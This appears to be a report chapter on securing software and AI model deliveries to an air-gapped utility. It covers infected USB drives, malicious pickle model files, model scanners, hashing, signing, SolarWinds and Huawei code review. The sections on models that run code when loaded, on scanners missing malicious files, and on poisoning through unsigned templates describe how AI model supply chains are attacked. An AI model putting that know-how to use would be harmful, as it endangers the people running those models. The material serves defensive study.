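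Under the guidance, staff should also scan a drive with up-to-date software before and after each transfer. If the receiving equipment can't run a scanner, as is often the case with industrial machines, they should scan the drive on another approved computer. Many sites keep a dedicated scanning station at the entrance for this purpose. Logs should record the user, the computer, the drive's serial number and the time. Such a log could have helped the Pentagon's investigators in 2008, when they were sorting through thousands of unlabelled suspect drives. Staff should also reformat drives before using them in a different environment.

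Infected drives are still common enough to justify the trouble. Honeywell, which makes industrial control equipment, reported 1,826 distinct threats on USB devices in the first quarter of 2025, including 124 it had not seen before. Honeywell sells the scanning stations that produced this figure, so it benefits when readers find the figure alarming. The figure also doesn't show what share of drives are infected, which would be more useful to a plant.

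Much of this malware is old. Forescout's *NIST Compliance for SP 1334* warns about Ramnit, once known for stealing bank details, which now infects engineering workstations and can arrive on a single USB drive. Forescout sells security products too, but its warning fits the history of Agent.btz, which also came from a malware family that experts had dismissed as a minor nuisance.

### What would have stopped them

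Basic precautions would probably have stopped Agent.btz. Shachtman says that banning drives and turning off Autorun both contain worms of this family, and turning off Autorun takes almost no effort. Scanning would also have had a good chance of catching the worm, because F-Secure had a sample four months before the NSA found it on SIPRNet. A rule that drives for the classified network must never touch an outside computer would have prevented infection through the internet café, if people had obeyed it.

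Stuxnet would have got past several of the same controls. Turning off Autorun would have blocked the main USB route of the June 2009 version, but the 2010 versions used the shortcut flaw instead. Antivirus scanners had no record of the worm for its first year. A scanning station running Windows might even have become infected when it displayed the drive's contents, and then infected the next drive. It therefore makes sense to build the station on a different operating system or to wipe it regularly.

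Allowlisting might have worked if the plant had approved each file by its hash, which should have rejected the drivers. A list that accepted anything signed by a reputable hardware company would have let them in. A complete ban on USB drives would have closed one route, but the plant still needed a way to get project files from its contractors. The best chance of limiting the damage was probably to measure the centrifuges' speed independently and to compare each controller's program with a trusted copy, using a computer never connected to the others.

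NIST wants organisations to use only their own drives, but the pump utility receives the product on the vendor's drive. The engineers can treat that drive as untrusted, read it only at the scanning station and copy the files they need to one of the utility's own drives. This keeps the vendor's drive off the pump network, but the vendor's files still reach it because the engineers have to install them for the product to work.

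## Infected drives and discs supplied by legitimate vendors

IBM, Schneider Electric and the printer company Procolored all shipped products with USB drives that carried malware, apparently without knowing it. In a fourth case, somebody seems to have deliberately altered a disc of photographs from a scientific conference. None of these deliveries contained an AI model, but the recipients, like the pump utility, had reason to trust them because they knew the sender.

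### IBM's set-up tool

In spring 2017 IBM warned customers that the USB drives that came with some of its Storwize enterprise data storage systems might contain malicious code. According to IBM's *Storwize USB Initialization Tool may contain malicious code*, the affected drives had part number 01AC585 and came with the V3500, V3700 and first-generation V5000 models.

Each drive held a tool for setting up a new system. When a technician plugged the drive into an ordinary laptop and started the tool, the tool copied itself and an infected file to a temporary folder on the laptop. This happened on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The tool never opened the infected file, so the malware did nothing unless somebody ran it by hand.

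The storage system was in even less danger. Lenovo, which sold the same IBM-made hardware, explained in a notice of 27 April that the tool only wrote a text file to the drive. The technician then moved the drive to the storage system, which read the file and wrote another back. The system never ran a program from the drive, so it would probably have been safe from far more harmful malware too.

IBM told customers who had used one of the drives that they should make sure their antivirus software had removed the file, or delete the temporary folder themselves. They should then either destroy the drive, or replace the tool on it with a fresh copy downloaded from IBM and scan the drive. The second step also applied to unused drives.

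The malware was a dropper, a program that installs other malware. Threatpost reported that more than half of its known infections were in Russia and India. Security companies had first spotted it in 2012, according to iTnews' *IBM shipped malware on USB sticks*, and SecurityWeek reported that 57 of 61 antivirus engines recognised it at the end of March 2017. A routine scan before shipping would almost certainly have caught it.

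IBM's list of antivirus products that detected the file is dated 30 and 31 March, so somebody was apparently examining the file about four weeks before Lenovo's notice. IBM wouldn't tell Threatpost where in the supply chain the infection happened, and it didn't publish how many drives it had sent out.

### Schneider Electric's supplier

Schneider Electric's *Security Notification* of 24 August 2018 concerns USB drives that came with two products for solar power systems, the Conext ComBox and the Conext Battery Monitor. CyberScoop's *Schneider Electric snafu shows the need to stay vigilant over supply chain* quotes the company saying that some drives "were contaminated with malware during manufacturing by one of our suppliers".

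The drives held only manuals and optional utilities, so Schneider told customers to throw them away and to scan any computer that had used one. It said all the major antivirus products could block the malware. SecurityWeek asked what the malware was and how many customers had received it, but got no reply (*Malware Found on USB Drives Shipped With Schneider Solar Products*).

Schneider didn't name the supplier either. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, suggested several candidates in aDolus' *Who Infected Schneider Electrics’ Thumbdrive?* (2018), including the drives' manufacturer, a company that copied the files onto them and a company that added the branding. Any of these would probably have had other customers, who couldn't know that their own drives might be infected. Byres's company sells software checks to industrial firms, but the worry is reasonable.

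Byres also doubted that the warning would reach the people who used the drives. A purchasing manager could fail to pass it on, or it could go to an engineering firm that no longer worked at the site. The pump utility could easily have this problem if the vendor's only contact is whoever signed the order.

Bryan Singer, another industrial security specialist, told CyberScoop that manufacturers would do better to offer such material on their own customer websites. This would cut out the companies that make and copy the drives, but it wouldn't help if the vendor's own copies were already infected, as Procolored's were.

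### Procolored's "false positive"

In 2025 the technology writer Cameron Coward was reviewing a $5,999 printer from Procolored, a Chinese company. He describes in *The Maker's Toolbox* how he unzipped a standard Microsoft component from the printer's USB drive. Windows Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, immediately quarantined it as Floxif, a virus that attaches itself to other programs.

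Microsoft offers the component on its own website, so Coward downloaded a clean copy there. He then had trouble with PrintExp, the program that controls the printer, and followed a link on Procolored's website to get a new copy. Google Chrome detected a worm and blocked the download. When Coward contacted Procolored's technical support, an agent denied there were any viruses and called the alerts a mistake.

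Coward asked for help on Reddit, and Karsten Hahn, a malware researcher at the security company G Data, took up the case. Hahn examined about 8 gigabytes of Procolored's public downloads, covering six printer models. CyberInsider reports that his scan produced 39 detections in 20 different files, so some infected files appeared more than once.

Hahn found two kinds of malware. XRed let a remote operator record keystrokes, take screenshots and delete files. SnipVex, which nobody had documented before, substituted the thief's address for any cryptocurrency address a user copied, so that the user would pay the thief. It also copied itself into other programs. According to SecurityWeek's *Printer Company Procolored Served Infected Software for Months*, G Data thought SnipVex had probably spread this way on a developer's computer or on the servers that assembled the software, which would explain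 why so many downloads carried it. Hahn didn't find Floxif in the downloads, so Coward's drive may have picked up a separate infection.

Procolored had last updated the files in October 2024 and removed them around 8 May 2025, so the infected versions were available for at least six months. The criminals seem to have abandoned the malware before the October update. XRed's control servers had been offline since early 2024. The thief's wallet had taken in about 9.3 bitcoin, worth more than $900,000, but received nothing after March 2024, so the October files can't account for that money. Procolored said no customer had complained of a theft. SnipVex could still damage computers, however, because it could keep infecting programs without an operator.

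PC Gamer's *This $6,000 professional grade direct transfer printer comes with plenty of viruses* reports that Hahn thought it unlikely that anyone had planted the malware deliberately, since an attacker had little to gain from something so outdated. Procolored told G Data that it had originally used USB drives to move the software to its website, which might have introduced a virus. According to Neowin's *This printer company served you malware for months*, the company also suggested that some foreign operating systems might mistake PrintExp for malware because its default language was Chinese. The USB explanation is plausible, but the language setting doesn't explain why Defender had flagged a Microsoft component or why Hahn had found real malware in the files.

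Procolored later told Coward that PrintExp was safe because its hash matched the one on the company's website. However, a matching hash can't reveal an infection that was present when the company calculated it. Procolored admitted that its distribution of software on USB drives had lacked oversight. G Data checked the replacement packages and found them clean.

Many other owners had reported viruses before Coward noticed them, and many seemed willing to overlook them. Coward still finished the review, but used versions with no reported viruses on an isolated computer.

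### The conference disc

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a highly skilled spying group active since at least 2001. In one operation, it targeted scientists who had attended a conference in Houston in 2009. After they got home, some received a CD in the post with the proceedings and a slideshow of photographs. The organisers had sent out a similar disc, but these copies also contained spyware.

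According to Securelist's *Equation Group*, the disc used Autorun to start a program that exploited flaws in Windows, including two that Microsoft had not yet fixed, to gain administrator privileges. The program then played the slideshow. If it found certain security products, or if the date was later than 1 July 2010, it did nothing more. Otherwise it installed a small piece of spyware that sent the attackers basic information about the computer, so they could decide whether the owner was worth more effort. The program dates from 23 December 2009, and Kaspersky's researchers think the group made it specially for this disc.

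Kaspersky calls the method interdiction: attackers intercept goods in transit and replace them with altered versions. It didn't blame the organisers or know exactly how the attackers had swapped the discs. An accomplice at a company that copied the discs could also have done it, so interception in the post is likely but unproven. Kaspersky also found the group's spyware alongside the genuine installer on an installation CD for software from Oracle, the database company. That CD is closer to what the pump utility would receive.

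Kaspersky didn't say who ran the group. The security expert Schneier (2015) called it "almost certainly the NSA" in *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools*. The NSA had shut down Agent.btz a year before the Houston disc.

### How the four cases compare

| Delivery | Likely point of infection | Who found it | Time before discovery | What recipients could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
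| IBM Storwize drive | Unknown | IBM | Not public | Scan the drive |
| Schneider Electric drive | A supplier's factory | Not public | Not public | Scan the drive, or download the manuals instead |
| Procolored drive and downloads | A developer's computer or build server | A reviewer, then G Data | At least six months for the downloads | Scan the files and get a second opinion on any alert |
| Houston conference disc | In the post | Kaspersky | About five years | Compare the disc's hash with one from the organisers |

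Ordinary antivirus software could detect the malware in all three accidental cases. This is partly because customers are much less likely to discover malware that common scanners miss, so fewer of those cases become public. Kaspersky discovered the Equation Group only because its researchers were studying a computer in the Middle East that several other spying groups had also infected.

A scan would have been much less useful against the Houston disc because the attackers had planned for antivirus software. Turning off Autorun would have stopped the program from starting by itself, but a scientist who wanted to see the photographs might well have clicked on it anyway. A hash of the clean original, sent separately, would have shown that the disc had been switched. Conference organisers don't normally send hashes with photographs, but recipients can reasonably expect one from a software vendor.

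### Why customers switch off warnings

Procolored's support agent gave a common answer that is often correct, because antivirus programs do flag harmless software, especially when a detection rule is too broad. IVPN, a VPN provider, tells customers that an installer from its own website is "100% secure" and that they should add it to their antivirus program's exceptions. Keenfinity's *Why is Configuration Manager being flagged as malware by my antivirus solution?* calls the alert a known issue and "not an actual infection". It more cautiously suggests only a temporary exception for the specific files, within the customer's own security rules. There is no sign that either company's software was infected, but their advice relies on the official source being clean, which was not the case with Procolored.

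Customers also learn from experience to ignore alerts. Suppose the pump utility installs 1,000 vendor packages over the years. One contains malware, and the scanner flags it along with five clean ones. An engineer who dismisses all six alerts will be right five times but will install the infected package.

False alarms also waste time. *Decreasing false alarms in enterprise security products*, by the antivirus-testing company AV-Comparatives, warns that false alarms can block legitimate business products and encourage people to disable security measures or ignore warnings. An engineer who faces an installation deadline, and whose vendor says the alert is a mistake, has a strong incentive to click "Allow".

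The exception can also remain in place after installation. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) explains that Windows users can allow a single file or exclude its whole location from scanning. If they exclude the folder, the antivirus program will also ignore files added there later, including the vendor's next update. G Data advised Procolored's customers to check for exclusions they had made for the printer software, because people tend to trust anything from the official vendor.

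An answer from someone other than the vendor is better. The engineers can update the scanner and scan the file again, since antivirus companies usually correct their mistakes through updates. They can also submit the file to the antivirus company, as text/plain describes for Microsoft. With a closed product, they may need the vendor's permission first because the file could be confidential. The vendor could submit it instead, as long as the engineers see the reply.

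### The pump vendor's installer

Suppose a technician at the pump vendor prepares the installer on a computer infected with a virus like SnipVex. The utility's scanning station flags the installer, the vendor's support desk calls the alert a false positive, and the engineers make an exception. They then run the installer, and the virus starts copying itself into other programs on the utility's computer before anyone loads the model.

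A virus might infect the runtime but not the weights, which aren't a program. Engineers could then test the model on old pump readings for a month and get excellent results, because the virus doesn't affect the predictions. Meanwhile, it could spread to the next drive somebody plugged in.

IBM's storage systems were protected because they only had to read a text file. The utility's own equipment has to run the pump model's runtime, so the utility can't rely on the same protection. Its engineers can at least try the installer in a sandbox first and go no further until they can explain any alert.

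Cleaning up afterwards would be slow. G Data recommends reformatting every drive and reinstalling the operating system on computers infected with this kind of virus. The utility would have no fault predictions in the meantime. The engineers couldn't reinstall the model from the original drive, so they would have to wait for the vendor to find the infection on its own computers and send a replacement.

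## Malicious model files, and what hashes and signatures prove

In early 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, that ran hidden code as soon as someone loaded them. If the pump vendor's weights file contains only numbers, it can't run code this way. But many developers save models in a format that can also hold instructions, and a weights file in that format can itself be malware.

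JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a model, uploaded by a new user called baller423, that connected to an outside server and let whoever ran that server control the machine that loaded the model. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a nearly identical model carried a notice telling people not to download it, so the uploader may have been a researcher. JFrog connected to the server from an isolated decoy computer containing fake secrets, but nobody sent a command, and the connection dropped after a day.

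Most of the other models were probably tests too. One only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog is inconsistent about this. It says its count covers only models with harmful payloads, but later says that most payloads came from researchers and bug hunters. It told Ars Technica that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. JFrog sells protection against such models, which gives it a reason to overstate the threat, so 10 is probably the better figure.

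### Why loading a model can run a program

Pickle is the Python language's built-in way to save objects, such as trained models, as files and rebuild them later, and PyTorch has long relied on it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most of the instructions build ordinary objects, such as lists of numbers. Some objects need a function to rebuild them, so pickle can also fetch a Python function by name and run it. Unless the developer adds restrictions, a pickle file can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the computer.

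All this happens during loading, before the model makes any predictions, so the pump utility's engineers could infect a computer just by opening the model to test it. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so loading the file can't run code hidden in it. It also leaves out the program that defines the model's structure, so the runtime has to supply that program.

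This protection covers only the safetensors file. Kellas and colleagues found that developers often keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors file, or add a pickle file of training settings when they adapt someone else's model. A safetensors file can also contain a backdoor.

For people who still have pickle files, PyTorch offers a restricted loader that allows only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues tried it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked all the malicious ones, but also 95 of the harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, works out which functions each software library's models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models and 51 of the harmless ones. PyTorch now turns on its restricted loader by default, but some libraries turn it off so that their models will load. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning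 Model Hosting* (2026), such compatibility problems are why few developers have adopted the safer loading options.

The utility can avoid most of this by requiring safetensors in the contract. If the vendor insists on pickle, the engineers should ask why and use the restricted loader.

### What scanners miss

Scanners try to detect malicious model files before anyone uses them, usually by looking for functions on a list of dangerous ones. In the same experiment, the scanner ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models. Five of those used functions that weren't on its list, and three fetched the harmful part from somewhere else. Another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40, partly because it didn't treat reading and writing files as suspicious. ModelTracer also has to load a model to watch it, so running it outside a sandbox is unsafe.

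In a newer comparison, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The last two columns below count only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
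| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read but also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Fickling flagged almost every file, so its warnings do very little to distinguish malicious files from harmless ones.

DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, works out what a file would do without running the dangerous steps, then asks a language model whether that behavior looks like normal loading. Its results are impressive, but the researchers also built the test set, and the results depend heavily on the language model. With the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were obvious demonstrations and not working attacks.

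Pickle remains common in 2026. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the files as unsafe, but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 and runs several pickle scanners, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Malicious files seem to be rare among its popular models, which are downloaded by thousands of people who can report problems. The pump model has far fewer users, so the utility's engineers might be the first to notice a problem.

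### How a hash works

The engineers also need to know whether their files are the ones the vendor sent. SHA-256, a widely used method of hashing, turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 bits. It works as follows:

1. The computer adds padding to the end of the file, including a record of the file's length, so that it divides exactly into blocks of 64 bytes.
2. It starts with eight fixed numbers of 32 bits each.
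3. It mixes the first block into those numbers through 64 rounds of adding, shifting and combining bits, which produces eight new numbers.
4. It does the same with every other block, starting each time from the previous result.
5. It joins the last eight numbers together and writes them as 64 characters, using the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f.

A 2-gigabyte weights file has about 31 million blocks. The result of hashing each block feeds into the next, so a change anywhere in the file gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An attacker would need about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, or roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros, to find a different file with the same hash by trial and error.

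### Three hashes for the pump model

The pump vendor calculates a hash for each of its three files and posts the list on its customer website. One of the engineers downloads the list on an office computer. The other calculates the hashes of the files on the drive, using the scanning station and a hashing program that did not come from the vendor's drive. They get these results, shortened here and invented for the example:

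| File | Hash on the vendor's list | Hash of the file on the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Installer | 3f9a12c7... | 3f9a12c7... |
| Runtime | b04e77d1... | 91c6e02a... |
| Weights | 6d21f5b8... | 6d21f5b8... |

The runtime is not the file on the vendor's list. Somebody may have swapped it in transit, the drive may be faulty, or the vendor may have shipped a newer version and forgotten to update the website. The hash can't show which of these happened. The engineers should stop and call the vendor, using the phone number in the contract, not one printed on the package.

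Recipients have to compare all 64 characters of the hash. If an attacker needed to match only the first eight, an ordinary computer could try the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities in under an hour.

If the vendor had put the list on the same drive as the files, the check would have been nearly useless against a thief at the courier's depot. The thief could have replaced the runtime and put the new file's hash in the list, so that all three hashes still matched. The check would still have detected accidental damage, such as a file that didn't copy properly, because the damaged file's hash wouldn't match the one in the list.

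A matching hash proves only that two files are the same, so a separate channel doesn't help if the vendor's master copy was already infected, as Procolored's was. The vendor would post the infected runtime's hash, and the engineers would again find three matches.

The engineers should also repeat the comparison after copying the files to the utility's own drive, and again just before installation. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking a model as close as possible to the moment of use, because somebody could change it after an earlier check.

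### What a signature adds

With a digital signature, the vendor no longer needs to send a new list by a separate route for each release. It creates a pair of keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to customers. The vendor hashes the list of files in a release and uses the private key to calculate a signature from that hash. The engineers use the public key to check that the signature matches the list. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes.

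The list and its signature can therefore travel on the drive. A thief who changed the runtime could also change its hash on the list, but the signature would no longer match the list. The public key has to arrive separately, because a thief could replace a key on the drive with their own and use it to sign the altered list.

None of this needs an internet connection. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a free signing tool, a customer can check a signature against a public key stored in a local file. The utility could carry the vendor's key across the air gap once and use it to check every delivery until the vendor changes keys.

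The engineers should also check the version number. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and somebody could send it in place of the new one.

A signature proves that somebody used the private key to sign the files. Usually that is the vendor, but it can be a thief who stole the key, as probably happened with Stuxnet. The vendor can protect the key by keeping it in a hardware device that signs files internally, so that a thief who breaks into the vendor's network can't simply copy it. But an intruder who controls the computer attached to the device might still be able to use it to sign a malicious file.

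Sigstore, the project behind the tool, also offers short-lived certificates, so the vendor has no long-term key to lose. It records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A vendor can spot a signature it didn't make, but only if someone monitors the log.

### A common format for signing models

A model often consists of many files, and a separate signature for each would be tedious to check. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) describes a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The vendor's software hashes every file in the bundle, including weights, settings and any datasets, and lists the hashes. A single signature covers the list and is stored in a separate file alongside the model, so the vendor can sign the model without altering it.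 Vendors can sign with their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore.

To check a model, the customer's software first verifies the signature, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the list. If any hash doesn't match, the whole bundle fails.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of its examples is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not what happened during Meta's training. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it puts on Hugging Face, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature "experimental". Google has built a prototype that automatically signs models when somebody uploads them to Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models (OpenSSF's *Case Study*, 2025).

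Customers have been slower to check signatures than these companies have been to make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verification is still a manual step in the systems that download and run models. The pump utility could require verification before installation, with one engineer running the check and the other recording the result.

Vendors also sometimes sign only part of a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and code around a model. Many publishers leave these files unsigned even when they sign the weights. Signing the whole release would have prevented the attack. For the pump model, this means one signature covering the installer, runtime, settings and weights.

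A developer's signature on the original model doesn't cover compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. Many people run these versions, and often somebody other than the developer made them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the process for an outsider to reproduce the files exactly. This doesn't mean the files were bad. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

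If the pump vendor compresses its model to fit the utility's computer, it should sign the compressed file. The engineers would then know that the vendor approved that file, but they would still have to trust that the vendor compressed it honestly.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a backdoor

In 2020 attackers put a backdoor into Orion, a program that many companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Its maker, SolarWinds, then signed the infected program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The case didn't involve AI or physical media, but it shows that a malicious product can carry a genuine signature.

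The intruders, whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had broken into SolarWinds by 2019. SecurityWeek reports that they tested their ability to change Orion in October 2019 and sent out the malicious updates between March and June 2020. KPMG's *Working together to mitigate the threat of future malware attacks* reports that malware called Sunspot waited on the build servers, the computers that turn source code into a finished program, until a new build began. It then inserted the backdoor through a temporary source file and cleaned up that file. A SolarWinds programmer who read the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

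The security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Krebs on Security (2021), also found that the swap took place before compilation, the step that produces the finished program. SolarWinds then signed the result. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* reports that the backdoor had almost 4,000 lines of code, and CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* notes that SolarWinds' own installer put it on customers' computers.

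KPMG's and CrowdStrike's findings indicate that SolarWinds itself signed the attackers' code, so the attackers didn't need to steal the signing key. Better key storage wouldn't have prevented this. CoSAI, however, mentions SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key.

A customer who checked the update would have found a valid signature and a hash that matched the company's copy. Those checks would have shown that SolarWinds had approved the file and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether the program was safe, because neither a hash nor a signature tests what a program does. A brief trial in a sandbox might have missed the backdoor too. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020), an analysis for the security company FireEye, reports that the backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation.

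Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company says US government estimates agree with its own. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, some customers had installed the update on air-gapped networks, where the backdoor couldn't contact its operators. The air gap stopped this backdoor because, like Agent.btz, it needed instructions from outside.

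An attacker on the pump vendor's build server could do the same to the runtime. To detect this, somebody would have to match the finished program to its source code, which the utility doesn't have. An attacker with access to the training computers could change the weights instead, and the vendor would sign those too. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that a later check can show whether anyone changed it in between, though this wouldn't reveal tampering during training.

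### An ingredients list for the model

A bill of materials for an AI model lists what went into it, which can include the training datasets, the software libraries and any earlier model the vendor started from. In a GitHub discussion of signing formats, the developer ralphbean distinguishes a bill of materials from a signature, which identifies who approved the files, and from a provenance record, which describes the process that produced them.

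The list is mainly useful after delivery. If researchers discover that a popular base model has a backdoor, or that a library has a serious flaw, the engineers can check the list to see whether their product contains it. Without it, they would have to ask the vendor and wait, and the vendor might not know either. The list should give exact versions and hashes, because a name like "PyTorch" covers many releases and only some may be affected.

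The software industry already has formats for bills of materials. Liu and Tsai mention one for AI, CycloneDX ML-BOM, but found that it and similar records don't contain enough information to prove that a compressed model came from the original. In its work on Kaggle, Google describes automatic bills of materials as a future plan.

A bill of materials is also only the vendor's description. Signing it makes it harder for the vendor to deny later, but a signed list can still be wrong or incomplete. SolarWinds couldn't have listed a backdoor it didn't know about. Even with an accurate entry for a dataset, the engineers couldn't tell from the list whether somebody had poisoned the data.

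The pump vendor may object that a full list would reveal its trade secrets or its other customers. It could still name the base model and the libraries, and say how many utilities supplied the pump records used for training and which years and climates those records cover. That would be enough for the engineers to check most security warnings, and to notice if none of the records came from a hot country.

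## Source code access through the UK's Huawei evaluation centre and source escrow

A customer who has the source code can build the program on a clean computer and compare the result with the delivered copy to look for the kind of tampering that SolarWinds missed. British reviewers spent about a decade trying to do this with telephone network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The public reports on their work are unusually frank about how much a customer can learn from a supplier's code, although the equipment wasn't an AI product and didn't arrive on a disc.

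### Why Britain opened the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. British phone and broadband companies had come to rely on Huawei's equipment, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei’s Involvement in Telecoms Networks* describes fears that the company might help the Chinese government gather intelligence. Huawei agreed with the British government to pay for the centre, where security specialists would examine its products.

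Huawei also owned the centre, so the government took steps to keep the company from controlling it. Every permanent employee needed the same security clearance as a British intelligence officer. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three failed to get clearance in 2017. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior staff. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei* reports that the centre's nickname was "The Cell".

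From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre's work. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government and the telecoms industry. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the fullest technical account of the centre's work, and all the board's members approved it, including those from Huawei.

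### What the reviewers could see

The reviewers read Huawei's source code in a secure building that the company had approved to hold all of it. They also set up working equipment as small copies of the operators' networks. At the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, and the NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. The board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) mentions a rare exception in 2019, when the centre withheld the full details of a serious flaw from Huawei so that the British side could deal with it first. The auditors also found three reports that had reached Huawei before anyone else that year, though all concerned low-impact problems.

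The reviewers depended on Huawei to send them what they asked for. In 2019, Huawei was late with 8 of their 57 requests for hardware and software. A much bigger problem was that for years it had not given them all the code.

### The struggle for binary equivalence

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the program that a computer runs. To establish binary equivalence, the reviewers had to build each product from the code they had inspected and compare the result with Huawei's official release. The two could differ, since a compiler may record harmless details such as the time of the build, but every difference had to have an explanation.

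HCSEC first tried this in 2011 but couldn't do it, because the Huawei team that supplied the code sent only the parts for features that British operators had bought. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to provide everything, and appears to have done so since 2017. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. The reviewers had therefore been inspecting an incomplete copy for about six years, though the board didn't accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

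Huawei and HCSEC began a trial with four products, but by mid-2018 they could repeatedly build only one of them from source, even with all the code. It was a piece of broadband equipment, and no British operator could install the version they could build because it depended on other software versions that the operators' networks didn't have.

The board blamed the way Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of the tools were long out of date, and some could produce different programs from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes contained different code. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By early 2019 the NCSC and HCSEC doubted that work on binary equivalence was worth continuing until Huawei redesigned its build process.

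Results improved in 2019, when HCSEC matched eight builds to their source. The board said this gave confidence that reviewers had inspected those specific products. But each match took a special project for Britain, whereas a well-run build process should produce one routinely. Huawei promised binary equivalence for every official release it sold to British operators from December 2020.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Builds matched to source | Board's conclusion |
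|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | No overall improvement in quality |

The figures for 2020 come from the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The pandemic reduced the number of evaluations that year because staff could read the code only inside the building.

### What the code was like

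In 2018 HCSEC compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The later version was meant to include Huawei's improvements.

One test concerned OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts connections. A product should normally contain one up-to-date copy, so that engineers can fix a flaw in one place. The older version of the base station software contained 70 full copies of four different OpenSSL releases, plus 304 partial copies. The newer version improved on this, with 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

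The reviewers also counted calls to functions that copy or write data in memory. The unsafe versions of these functions don't check whether the data fits in the space available, so an attacker who sends an oversized message may be able to take over the program. The software on one circuit board that handled outside traffic contained more than 8,400 calls to safe versions and about 1,200 calls to unsafe versions, which Huawei's own rules prohibited.

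Some of the source code was also misleading, because developers had redefined functions with "safe" in their names to call the unsafe versions. A search of the source for unsafe functions could easily have missed these calls, but the reviewers had counted the calls in the finished program. The board concluded that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An inspector therefore needs both the source and the binary, even when nobody suspects sabotage.

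A repair could also introduce a new problem. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time but also added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later it could offer only limited assurance, because it had learned more about what it didn't know. Huawei's products probably hadn't become much worse in the meantime.

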